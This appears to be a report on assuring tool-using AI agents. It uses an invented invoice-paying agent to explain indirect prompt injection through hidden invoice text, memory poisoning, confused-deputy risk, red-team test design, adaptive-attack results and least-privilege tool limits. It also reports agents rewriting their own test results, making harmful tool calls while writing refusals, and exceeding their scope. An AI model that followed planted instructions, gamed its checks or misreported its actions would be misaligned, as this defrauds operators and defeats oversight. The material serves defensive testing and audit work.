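# Assurance of AI Agents That Take Actions: What Auditors Should Test and How Tool Access Is Governed

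## What a tool-using agent is and why it is hard to check

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can choose actions and carry them out through tools. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading an inbox, querying a database or making a payment. A chatbot built on the same model might draft an email for a person to send, whereas an agent can send it itself. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. The notice covers only systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves.

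Large firms already commonly use such systems. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20,000 employees of the bank BNY are building agents on an internal platform, and that each week the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes after human review. The firms that run these agents, and their customers and regulators, need assurance, meaning justified confidence, backed by evidence others can inspect, that a system behaves as claimed. Assurance is unusually hard to achieve for agents because of how they work.

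### The agent loop

The software around the model is called the harness. It supplies the model's context, runs the tools the model requests, and applies checks. A run begins when the harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive. This consists of the operator's standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the task. The model processes the context as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and generates more tokens in reply. Its output is either a closing message or a tool call, which is a request to run one tool with particular arguments.

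The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness runs each tool call the model outputs, appends the result to the context and queries the model again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where it repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call. One turn can include hundreds of calls. When the context grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the history, so the text the model uses for a late decision may differ from the full record.

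Many tools reach the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). When the project behind the standard released the current version in July 2026, it counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The protocol has three parts. A server offers tools, such as access to a database. A client talks to exactly one server. The host is the application that creates the clients. Under *Architecture* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the host keeps the full conversation and enforces security policy and consent, while each server receives only the context it needs.

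A client requests a list of tools from the server. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a schema of the arguments the tool accepts. The model uses these entries to choose which tools to call. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but it uses "should", which is weaker than "must" in a technical standard, and developers can build whatever interface they like.

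### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a furniture maker sets up an agent to handle supplier invoices. The company is invented, the design is a plausible one, and the agent has four tools:

- `read_inbox` returns new messages and attachments from the invoice mailbox.
- `look_up_order` returns a purchase order: the goods, the agreed price, the delivery status and the supplier's bank account on file.
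- `create_payment` takes an account number, an amount and a reference, and instructs the bank to send the money.
- `send_reply` sends an email to any address.

The company's instructions tell the agent to pay any invoice that matches a delivered order and to email the accounts clerk about anything else. After each run, the harness saves a short note on the supplier and loads it into the context next time.

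On a normal morning, a timber merchant emails an invoice for €4,180 against order 7731. The harness starts a run, and the model first outputs a call to `read_inbox`. The harness executes the call and appends the email and invoice to the context. The model then calls `look_up_order` with the number 7731, and the record shows oak boards at €4,180, delivered three days ago, with an account ending in 2206. The model calls `create_payment` with that account and amount, and the bank confirms the payment. The model then calls `send_reply` to tell the merchant the money is on its way. On the fifth query, it produces a closing message with no tool call, which ends the run.

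The model produced only text, but the harness turned one piece of that text into a bank transfer. This step makes checking an agent different from checking a chatbot. A chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an agent can send money that the company may never get back or an email that it cannot unsend. In a January 2026 notice, NIST asked the industry about the state of "undoes, rollbacks, or negations" for unwanted agent actions, so the agency did not regard the matter as settled.

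Irreversible harm also makes average scores misleading. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calculates a safety score as one minus the product of the probability that the agent breaks a rule and the expected severity of the breach. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of runs, always at the highest severity, would still score 0.99. If the furniture maker handles 20,000 invoices a year, with one run per invoice, there would be 200 serious breaches. For this reason, the paper keeps safety out of its overall reliability average and sets a hard constraint that safety must not worsen.

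### Instructions and data in one channel

In the normal run, the model received the company's instructions and the merchant's email in the same context, as one sequence of tokens, even though the company wrote the first and a stranger wrote the second. Prompt injection is text that exploits this to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct when the attacker types it to the model and indirect when the attacker hides it in material that the agent will read.

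The invoice agent is exposed to indirect injection because anyone who knows the mailbox address can send text to the model. A fraudster could send an ordinary-looking invoice with hidden instructions, in white text on a white page, to use a different bank account. If the model follows them, the fraudster has hijacked the agent without logging in to anything. Hijacking is the usual term for a successful indirect injection that produces an action the user did not ask for.

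Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a careless program passes them to the database to run. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database engine never runs the contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that current language models have no equivalent fix. A model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and has no internal mechanism for separating commands from content. Developers can label parts of the context, as Codex does by giving each item a ranked role, but rank only influences which instructions the model follows and doesn't enforce that separation. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable and that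 builders should plan for the damage it can do.

His article recasts the agent as a confused deputy, a trusted program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The idea comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, was allowed to write files in a system directory because it had to update a statistics file there. Users could name a file of their own to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it, destroying the billing information.

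Every component had worked as intended. Hardy traced the accident to the compiler having authority from both the user and Tymshare, with no way to specify which to use. The invoice agent has the same problem. The company's bank credential lets it move money, and the supplier's email supplies details of what to pay. When the model copies an account number from the email into `create_payment`, the sender chooses the destination of a payment made with the company's authority, and the bank receives a valid request from a valid customer.

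Hardy's remedy could work even if language models are, as David C says, "inherently confusable", because it changes what the deputy receives without changing its judgement. Hardy wanted programs to pass capabilities, which are references that identify a file and authorise its use in one step, so that a user could give the compiler access only to files the user already controlled. Similarly, if a payment tool accepted only an order number and took the account from the company's own records, the fraudster could not supply an account number, however confused the model became.

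### Why approving the parts does not approve the agent

The agent can do damage even without access to payments. If it can both look up purchase orders and reply to suppliers, it can find the prices a competitor charges and email them to whoever planted the request, though either permission alone is harmless. The software developer Simon Willison named the general pattern the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Model Context Protocol (2026) concluded in a March post that a tool's risk depends on which other tools share the session. An auditor who approved the furniture maker's tools one at a time could pass all four and miss the leak. A person can check the six pairs among four tools in an afternoon, but Hsu and colleagues describe an agent service at Stripe that connects to more than a thousand skills and tools,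 and a thousand tools make about half a million pairs.

The same input does not always produce the same action, either. Harnesses usually sample the model's output with some randomness, so the agent may pay a difficult invoice on Monday and refer an identical one to the clerk on Tuesday. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by running each task several times. If the agent succeeds in a share *p* of the runs, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the average over all tasks is the agent's outcome consistency. Success in nine runs out of ten gives 0.64, and five out of ten gives zero. Ten failures out of ten give a perfect 1, because the score reflects only repeatability, not whether the result was right. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which they assessed with this and other measures. The study predates the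 strongest models of late 2026, so the size of the gap may have changed. Whatever the model, an agent that mishandles a certain invoice one time in ten will get through ten test runs without an error about 35% of the time.

A test result can also go out of date as the agent changes. The model maker may release a new version. A server may change its list of tools, or the descriptions the model reads when choosing among them, while the agent is in service; MCP provides a notification for changes to the list. Saved notes change after every run. If a fraudster's email leads the harness to store a note that the timber merchant has moved banks, next month's run will treat that note as company knowledge. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a poisoned memory entry leads an assistant to report that a supplier payment meets policy, and a finance employee approves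 the fraudulent payment. Hsu and colleagues warn that a deployment can expand beyond its limits "without any explicit institutional decision".

When a payment goes astray, several parties have contributed. The model maker trained the model. The maker of each tool decided what requests the tool would accept. The operator, here the furniture maker, chose the tools, wrote the instructions and issued the credentials. They can easily leave risks that none of them controls. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which restricts what commands can access, covers only Codex's own command-line tool, and that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits. MCP lets a server label a tool as read-only, but a dishonest server can put that label on a tool that deletes files. Under the protocol, clients should therefore distrust labels from servers they have no reason to trust. According to the project's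 March post, most clients in practice trust a server once it is installed and check nothing else.

### Evaluation, red teaming, audit and assurance

People use the terms evaluation, red teaming, audit and assurance loosely, but the differences matter when money depends on them. An evaluation runs the agent on a set of tasks and scores the results. The furniture maker, for example, could replay 500 old invoices and count the correct payments. In red teaming, people or software play the attacker and look for failures, for instance by sending doctored invoices. An audit compares the system, its records and the organisation around it with stated criteria, and its credibility depends on the auditor's independence. An auditor might check that the bank credential has the payment limit set in the company's policy. Assurance is how much confidence all this evidence justifies in a given claim.

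Hsu and colleagues offer the most exact account of what such a claim should contain. Their working draft, which MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, circulated in September 2026, rejects the bare question of whether an agent is reliable. It ties the claim to one deployment D, with a particular model version, harness, set of tools and set of credentials, and gives it a scope:

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

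T is the degree of autonomy, on a scale from T0 (the agent only suggests) to T4 (it acts without anyone's approval at the time). O is the domain in which the agent may operate. A⁺ and A⁻ are the classes of action it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls that contain the agent. The invoice agent would sit at T3, since it handles the whole task and turns to a person when something does not match. O would be invoices from registered suppliers. A⁺ would include paying for delivered orders, A⁻ would include paying an account that is not on file, and C would be the controls that enforce those limits.

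An auditor can test each element of the claim. The claim about actions is false if the agent's credentials permit a payment outside A⁺, even if the agent has never made one. The furniture maker's agent, as described, fails this test because `create_payment` accepts any account number and only the model's behaviour limits payments to accounts on file. The claim about controls is false if a documented control is missing from the running system. The whole claim lapses after a fixed period or a material change, whichever comes first.

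Evidence for the claim comes in three grades. The institution can assert it from its own documents, validate it with tests in its own environment, or have a qualified independent assessor run the same tests and verify it. The scheme does not cover whether cybersecurity is adequate, so even a verified claim would not by itself establish that the invoice agent resists a determined fraudster.

### The OWASP list of agent risks

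Many security teams start their list of what can go wrong from the free security guidance published by OWASP, an online community. In December 2025 it released a list of ten risks for agents. The definitions below follow Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, and the last column applies them to the invoice agent.

| Risk | What goes wrong | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
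| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Planted instructions redirect the agent | Hidden text in an invoice diverts a payment |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses legitimate tools harmfully | It pays one invoice twice |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Someone exploits authority the agent holds or inherits | A stranger's email steers the company's bank credential |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Outside tools or updates arrive compromised | A tampered update alters the order server |
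| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent produces or runs harmful code | Arises if the company adds a tool that runs code |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | False stored information biases later runs | A planted note "confirms" new bank details |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Attackers forge or alter messages between agents | Arises if suppliers' agents deal with it directly |
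| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault spreads through linked systems | A wrong payment corrupts the accounts and then the budget |
| ASI09 Human–agent trust exploitation | People approve harm because they trust the agent | The clerk waves through a fraud marked as checked |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent drifts, or an attacker subverts it, and it exceeds its scope | It pays unmatched invoices to clear the queue |

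OWASP (2025) drew on more than 100 contributors and an expert review board with members from NIST and the Alan Turing Institute. Its list is therefore a good way to check whether a test plan has left something out, though it is a poor guide to how likely each item is. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which announced the list, gives a named incident or exploit for six of the ten entries but none for the other four, which include identity abuse and misplaced human trust. The entries also overlap. For example, the white-on-white invoice is a goal hijack, a misuse of the payment tool and an abuse of privilege.

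### Five views and four questions

Specialists give five answers about where confidence in an agent should come from. Red teamers would have skilled attackers try to hijack the agent before release, and would trust it to the extent that the attackers fail. Security architects would rather limit its tools under the rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task needs, and only for as long as it needs it. Joint guidance from six national cyber agencies also tends to favour this approach. Identity specialists want the agent to have its own credentials, which the company can restrict, trace and revoke. Advocates of runtime control would stop harmful actions as they happen, using rules outside the model that block certain tool calls, people who approve others, and software that monitors the rest. Auditors of organisations examine the company that runs the agent, asking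 who is accountable for it and what records the company keeps.

A company can combine all five, but its budget is limited, so it has to decide which to prioritize. That decision depends on four disputed questions. The first is whether failures come mainly from attackers or from the agent's own mistakes, since incidents so far include both. The second is whether training can make hijacking rare enough for an operator to accept the remaining risk. The third is whether human approvers and automatic monitors catch harmful actions or miss most of them. The fourth is whether passing a test shows how the agent will behave when it handles real invoices.

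## The case for attacking the agent before release

Approving an agent's parts does not show what the whole will do. Red teamers therefore argue that the only way to learn how an agent behaves under pressure is to have people or programs try to make it misbehave before a criminal does. Government evaluators in the US and Britain also test agents this way.

A model that refuses harmful requests in chat may still act on them when it has tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, and put each request to a model both in plain chat and with tools available. Of the harmful requests a model had refused in chat, between 10% and 52%, depending on the model, led to an unsafe tool call once it had tools. The tool versions of the prompts named the tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. The five models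 were open-weight, and several were old by late 2026, so the rates may not hold for the newest agents. Still, the results are a good reason not to infer what an agent will do from what its model refuses in chat.

A successful attack is also unusually clear evidence, much easier to interpret than a failed one. If a tester's email makes the invoice agent pay an account that is not on file, the company knows the agent can do that, regardless of its documentation, and has a recorded case to reproduce and fix.

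### A tool-abuse test, step by step

Tool abuse is harmful use of a tool the agent has permission to use, whether an attacker or the agent's own error causes it. A test for it begins with a threat model, which is a written statement of what the attacker can and cannot control. In *HarnessRisk* (2026), a benchmark for harnesses, attackers control the content of the files and messages the agent processes, and can supply untrusted extensions. They cannot call trusted tools, change protected data or rewrite the operator's instructions, so they can do harm only through the agent. At the furniture maker, the attacker might be a fraudster who can email the invoice mailbox and register as a supplier, but cannot log in to the bank or edit purchase orders. The company needs a second threat model with no attacker, in which a hurried clerk gives the agent vague instructions.

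The testers then list every route text can take to the model. For the invoice agent, these are the body of an email, its attachments, the sender's name, any order record field a supplier can fill in, the bank's confirmation messages, the tool descriptions and notes saved from earlier runs. They also list the calls that can do damage, which here are `create_payment` and `send_reply`. Each attack tries to use text from one of these routes to trigger one of those calls.

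Attacker goals have to be specific enough for a program to check. "Defraud the company" is too vague, but a program can compare the bank's records with the supplier list to see whether money went to an account not on file.

Next, the testers build a copy of the agent's surroundings that is realistic enough to bring out its normal behaviour and isolated enough to be safe. The best-known design, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), simulates four settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. Each has a state, which is the data its applications store, such as an inbox or a list of transactions. The agent reads and changes that state with about 70 tools. Testers can insert attack text at set places in the data, such as the body of an email, so that the agent comes across it while doing its job.

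AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. In one banking task, which is close to the furniture maker's, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible elsewhere. The framework pairs every task with every goal in the same setting, so the workspace's 40 tasks and 6 goals make 240 pairs. The four settings together make 629. The framework also runs each attacker goal by itself as an ordinary request, a precaution described in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). If the agent cannot carry out the goal even when its user asks, a failed attack is no evidence that it resists attacks.

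The furniture maker's test copy would need a fake bank, invented suppliers and a mail server that delivers nothing, and it should contain no real credentials. It should have no route to the open internet, because agents under test have already harmed outsiders. The scoring program and the correct answers must also be out of the agent's reach. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) cites an audit that found agents could rewrite their own test results by inserting code through configuration files.

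Testers decide whether an attack succeeded by comparing the environment's state before and after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues use short deterministic programs for this, since an injection that works on the agent might also work on a second language model acting as judge. The agent's own account is also unreliable. In the experiments of *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6% of the harmful tool calls came with a genuine written refusal in the same turn, so a tester who read only the reply would have recorded a pass. Testing software can miss such calls too. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming toolkit, scores a model's replies but does not by itself observe tool calls, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), which advises teams to record the actual calls and compare them with what the agent said.

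For the invoice agent, the comparison should cover the bank ledger, the outgoing mail and the saved notes. A false note about a supplier's bank details is a successful attack even if no money has moved yet.

AgentDojo turns these comparisons into three scores. The first is the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack. The second is the share of cases under attack in which it completes the task correctly and without harmful side effects. The third is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. An auditor needs all three, because an agent that refused every invoice would have an attack success rate of zero but would fail every task that required paying one.

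The testers repeat each case because the model's output varies from run to run. When the agent fails a case, the developers fix the problem and the testers run the whole set again, because a reworded instruction that stops one attack may let in another. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends that teams also repeat tests when the model, the prompts or the guardrails change. A retest should include attacks that the developers did not see while working on the fix. Otherwise the agent could pass with a filter that blocks only the doctored invoices already in the test.

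### What the test should cover

| Category | What the testers do | What counts as failure in the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking through each data source | Plant an instruction in the email, the attachment and the order record in turn | It makes a payment or sends an email that nobody at the company asked for |
| Dangerous arguments | Tempt the agent to give a permitted tool a harmful value | It pays an account that is not on file, or more than the order price |
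| Harmful chains of permitted calls | Set goals that need several harmless-looking steps | It looks up a competitor's prices and emails them out |
| Poisoned tool descriptions | Alter the description that a test server supplies | It copies every payment confirmation to an outside address |
| Poisoned memory | Plant a false note in one run and watch later runs | It pays next month's invoice to the account in the note |
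| Data leakage | Put marked, fake secrets in the records | A marked secret turns up in an email or a payment reference |
| Runaway cost | Supply tasks that invite endless retries | Its tool calls or model charges exceed a set limit |
| Corrupted tool results | Return stale, partial or contradictory records | It pays although the delivery record is missing |
| Ordinary ambiguous tasks | Give honest but incomplete instructions | It guesses which of two similar orders the clerk meant |

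Simple rules can check tool calls for dangerous arguments. Gupta and colleagues wrote 20 such rules, one for each tool in their test. One type looks for an approval number that is missing or replaced with a value such as "skip_approval", and another looks for an outside recipient whom nobody has approved. The rules also flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, depending on the model, so a person should review the flagged runs before anyone reports a failure rate.

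Each data source needs its own test because an agent that resists an attack in one place may be vulnerable to it in another. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in AgentDojo, putting identical attack text in either a tool's output or its description. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, the model that was safer when the attack was in the tool's output was not the safer one when it was in the description. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through tool output and 74.6% through descriptions, while the rates for GPT-4.1 were 54.9% and 6.8%. Those two models are extreme cases. For the median model, testing tool output alone understated the higher of the two rates by only 1.4 percentage points, but a company cannot know before testing whether its model is typical.

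Agents that chain actions and keep memory need tests that run longer than a single exchange. *AgentHazard* (2026) builds cases from steps that each look reasonable but together cause harm, such as unauthorised access or destruction of data. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) describes attacks in which harmful content enters the agent's stored state in one interaction and influences an action in a later one. Testers who wiped the invoice agent's notes between runs to keep their results tidy would miss this failure.

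The last row of the table involves no attacker. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 69 routine jobs in operating software systems, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a service, with 32 versions of the instruction for each. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target and how much damage a mistake would do. The agents worked in sealed containers without asking for approval, and a program compared the system before and after.

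Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent acted on the wrong target or did more than it should have in 27% to 46% of all runs, and in 56% to 68% of the runs in which it acted at all. Vague references to the target caused most of these errors. When the instruction named a unique target, 68% of the runs with an action were correct and stayed within scope, compared with 9% for the vaguest references, such as "the old one". The agents acted almost as often when the stakes were high (64.0% of runs) as when they were low (65.5%). Several of the models were small and cheap, and the instructions were deliberately vague, so these are not accident rates for real deployments. They do show that a test consisting only of attacks would miss failures caused by ambiguous instructions. The furniture maker's clerk, for example, might well write "pay the outstanding one" when a supplier has two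 open invoices.

### Why old attacks are not enough

In January 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, showed how much a test result can depend on who wrote the attacks. For *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, CAISI used AgentDojo to test agents built on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. CAISI first fixed bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios. It also added more serious attacker goals, such as running a program from an untrusted address, copying out a user's files in bulk, and sending tailored phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet.

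The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against the same model, using a random selection of the workspace tasks, and measured them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. An auditor who had used only the existing attacks would have underestimated the model's vulnerability because those attacks were weak. The new attacks worked on the held-back tasks, so they evidently exploited a weakness in the agent rather than a quirk of a few tasks. They also worked in the other three settings, for which they had not been designed.

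The 81% applies to a model from 2024, and CAISI has since helped to publish data from a large public competition to attack newer agents. The figure is dated, but later research supports testing with adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used such attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12. The gap was smaller in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which compared defences on one small open model. The strongest fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time on average and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%, so a rate measured with fixed attacks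 could still be about half the real one.

CAISI also broke its results down by attacker goal. The mean success rate across five goals, ranging from a harmless email to a ransom demand, was 57%. Running a malicious script, which could enable many further attacks, succeeded more often than the mean, while bulk data theft succeeded less often but would do great damage. The furniture maker should likewise report unauthorised payments separately from unwanted emails, since a combined rate could improve even as unauthorised payments became more common.

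When the staff tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Testing each case only once, as AgentDojo does by default, therefore understates the risk from an attacker who can keep sending emails. The 80% figure also shows that the agent consistently resisted some of the attackers' goals but was easily led to carry out others. If every attempt had had the same independent 57% chance of success, the average after 25 attempts would have been close to 100%.

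### Using the agent's code to direct the attack

Testers with limited time need to know which parts of an agent to attack, especially when it has a thousand tools. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, AgentLens, that narrows the search by building a graph from the agent's source code and configuration files. The nodes are components, such as tools, memory and the functions that query the model, and the edges show which component calls another or passes data to it. The program then marks suspected weaknesses on the nodes, using public vulnerability databases and its own scan of the code. It also attaches the agent's guardrails, such as input checks and approval prompts, to the components they protect.

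AgentLens follows the edges from each point where outside text can enter to operations that could do damage, such as running a command or writing a file. It discards duplicate paths. A language model then writes a test input for each remaining path and a plausible conversation of up to five turns in which to deliver it. AgentLens runs the conversation against the real agent with its defences in place, and counts a flaw only if the run violates a security condition that the researchers defined beforehand.

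Applying the method by hand to the invoice agent quickly reveals three paths. The first runs from `read_inbox` through the model to `create_payment`, and nothing along it checks the account number. The second runs from `read_inbox` to a saved note, and from there into next month's payment. The third runs from `look_up_order` to `send_reply` and could send prices outside the company. A team with one day for testing should start with these paths.

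Lv and colleagues ran AgentLens on five popular open-source coding agents. It took about 40 minutes per agent and produced 70 paths, of which 44 led to confirmed flaws. Twelve of the flaws now have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. On Langflow, a tool for building agents, AgentLens found 11 confirmed flaws, while a program that reads code without running it found none.

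In the coding agent Aider, a file in a software project could present the address of an internal service as a page of documentation. Aider asked the user to confirm before fetching the address but did not check where it led. In Roo-Code, another coding agent, a proposed edit could change files outside the folder the agent was supposed to work in. Restrictions on tools are software and can have flaws like these, so red teamers still need to attack the agent to find out whether the restrictions work.

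AgentLens needs access to the source code, which a company that rents its agent from a supplier may not get. All five agents it was tested on write software, so its performance on an agent that handles payments is unknown. It also missed 5 of 20 known vulnerabilities in the agent OpenClaw.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the testers send the invoice agent 300 doctored invoices, each an independent trial, and none of them hijacks it. The measured attack success rate is zero, but the true rate *p* could be higher. The chance of seeing no hijack in 300 trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

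(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. This follows from the rule of three, a shortcut that puts the bound at roughly 3/*n* after *n* clean trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that showing a rate below 1% at this confidence level takes at least 299 clean trials, and that showing one below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A report should name its method, because other formulas give slightly different bounds. *NetInjectBench* (2026) reports no unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios, with an upper bound of 1.58%. The rule of three would give 1.25%, but the paper uses a two-sided interval.

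A bound of 1% may sound reassuring, but a fraudster can send more than one invoice. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

So an agent that passes all 300 trials could still be one that a persistent fraudster would probably defeat with 100 emails. To keep the chance of any success in 100 attempts below 5%, the fraudster's success rate per attempt would have to be under about 0.05%. Showing that would take about 5,840 clean trials.

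All of this assumes independent trials, and real tests often fall short of that. Testers tend to write a few templates and vary the details, so that if one version fails, its siblings probably will too. Kaur applies a standard correction, in which *m* is the number of versions per template and ρ measures how alike their results are:

effective trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If the 300 invoices came from 12 templates with 25 versions each, and ρ were 0.1, they would be worth about 88 independent trials, and the upper bound would rise from 1% to roughly 3.4%. Kaur treats the correction as approximate, but it certainly raises the bound.

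Adaptive attackers violate the assumption more thoroughly because they learn from each attempt. A fraudster whose first invoice fails will change the second, and by the eightieth may know a good deal about what the agent checks. The attempts no longer share a single *p*, so neither formula applies. Kaur concludes that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the response to the one before, has run one trial. An independent repetition requires a different operator who starts again without the first operator's notes.

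Counting attack attempts instead of scenarios can make an agent look much safer than the evidence supports. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) set AI attackers on several models in 100 scenarios, where the goal was to trigger a harmless but unrelated tool call. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, running without the separate defences that normally surround it, resisted three weaker attackers in every scenario, although each could make 150 attempts per scenario. Treating one such attacker's 15,000 attempts as independent trials would give an upper bound of 0.02% on its success rate, while counting the 100 scenarios would give 3%. Even the 3% bound applies only to that attacker. The strongest attacker succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts, and in 34 when it could make up to 320.

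An adaptive attack may also fail because it has no early successes to learn from. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training models to resist injections, reports testing its own defence with an automated attack of this kind. In most set-ups the attack never succeeded, so it had nothing to build on. The paper does not treat this as evidence of robustness against adaptive attackers and claims only that its method resists fixed attacks.

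A failed campaign can still be worth something if the attackers are known to be good. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a red team breaks an agent that is in fact unsafe, and *q*₀ the chance that it breaks one whose risk is acceptable. In Kaur's analysis, *n* independent campaigns that all fail multiply the odds that the agent is unsafe by

((1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀))ⁿ

With *q*₁ at 0.9 and *q*₀ at 0.1, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the agent is unacceptable by a factor of 9, and three cut them by a factor of 729. If the team would also break 85% of acceptable agents, perhaps because it counts trivial lapses as successes, one failure cuts the odds by only a third. A high attack success rate elsewhere is therefore a poor credential for a red team unless the team can also tell acceptable agents from unacceptable ones.

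The furniture maker can estimate *q*₁ by giving the same team, without warning, a version of the agent with a known weakness. If they miss it, their failure to find a weakness in the real agent is only weak evidence that it is safe. Estimating *q*₀ is harder because it requires an agent already known to be acceptable. Kaur recommends that evaluators publish both figures, along with the number of trials and how they defined a trial. Few do, and Kaur notes that almost none report how often their procedure succeeds against a model known to be unsafe.

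## The case for limiting what the agent's tools can do

An agent that passes 300 trials without a failure may still be fooled by a fraudster who sends a hundred emails. Security architects therefore assume that somebody will fool the model, and they restrict the agent's tools so that a fooled agent can do little harm. On this view, the furniture maker doesn't need to know how often a doctored invoice hijacks its agent, provided a hijacked agent cannot pay a stranger. The limit on payments is also easier to check than the rate of hijacking, because ordinary software with fixed rules decides whether a payment goes through.

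In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which each user and program has only the access it needs. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from accidents and errors, so the principle applies to an agent's own mistakes as well as to attacks. They also argued that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it and should check every access, and both principles apply to agents too.

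The invoice agent has far more privilege than it needs. Its job is to pay known suppliers for goods that have arrived, yet `create_payment` will send any amount to any account and `send_reply` will write to anyone. The bank credential does not limit this privilege. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions its holder may take there.

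### Which powers to keep apart

The invoice agent has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta: private data in the order records, untrusted content in the mailbox, and a way to send information out through `send_reply`. Removing `send_reply` would not be enough, because a hijacked agent could still leak a competitor's prices by paying the fraudster one cent and writing the prices in the payment reference. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is skeptical of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks and advises against combining all three parts when assembling one's own set of tools.

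The trifecta concerns stolen data. Invoice fraud needs only two ingredients, a stranger's text and a tool that moves money. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case as well. It lets an agent have at most two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can have access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

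An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

The furniture maker could drop A by letting the agent read mail only from registered suppliers, but a fraudster who had broken into a supplier's mailbox would still get through. Dropping B would cut off the order records and the bank, which the agent needs to do its job. The remaining option is to narrow C. The email assistant in Meta's example satisfies the rule by sending only to trusted recipients, so an invoice agent that could pay only accounts on file and write only to addresses on file would arguably comply too. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that it does not protect against agents' mistakes.

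### From allow lists to rules about context

The simplest restriction is an allow list, which limits an agent to the tools named on it. This would stop a hijacked invoice agent from using a file-deletion tool that somebody had connected for another purpose, but it would not prevent fraudulent payments, because the agent needs `create_payment` for its legitimate work.

Limiting the arguments a tool accepts restricts the agent further. The company could cap each payment or, following Hardy's remedy, use a payment tool that accepts only an order number.

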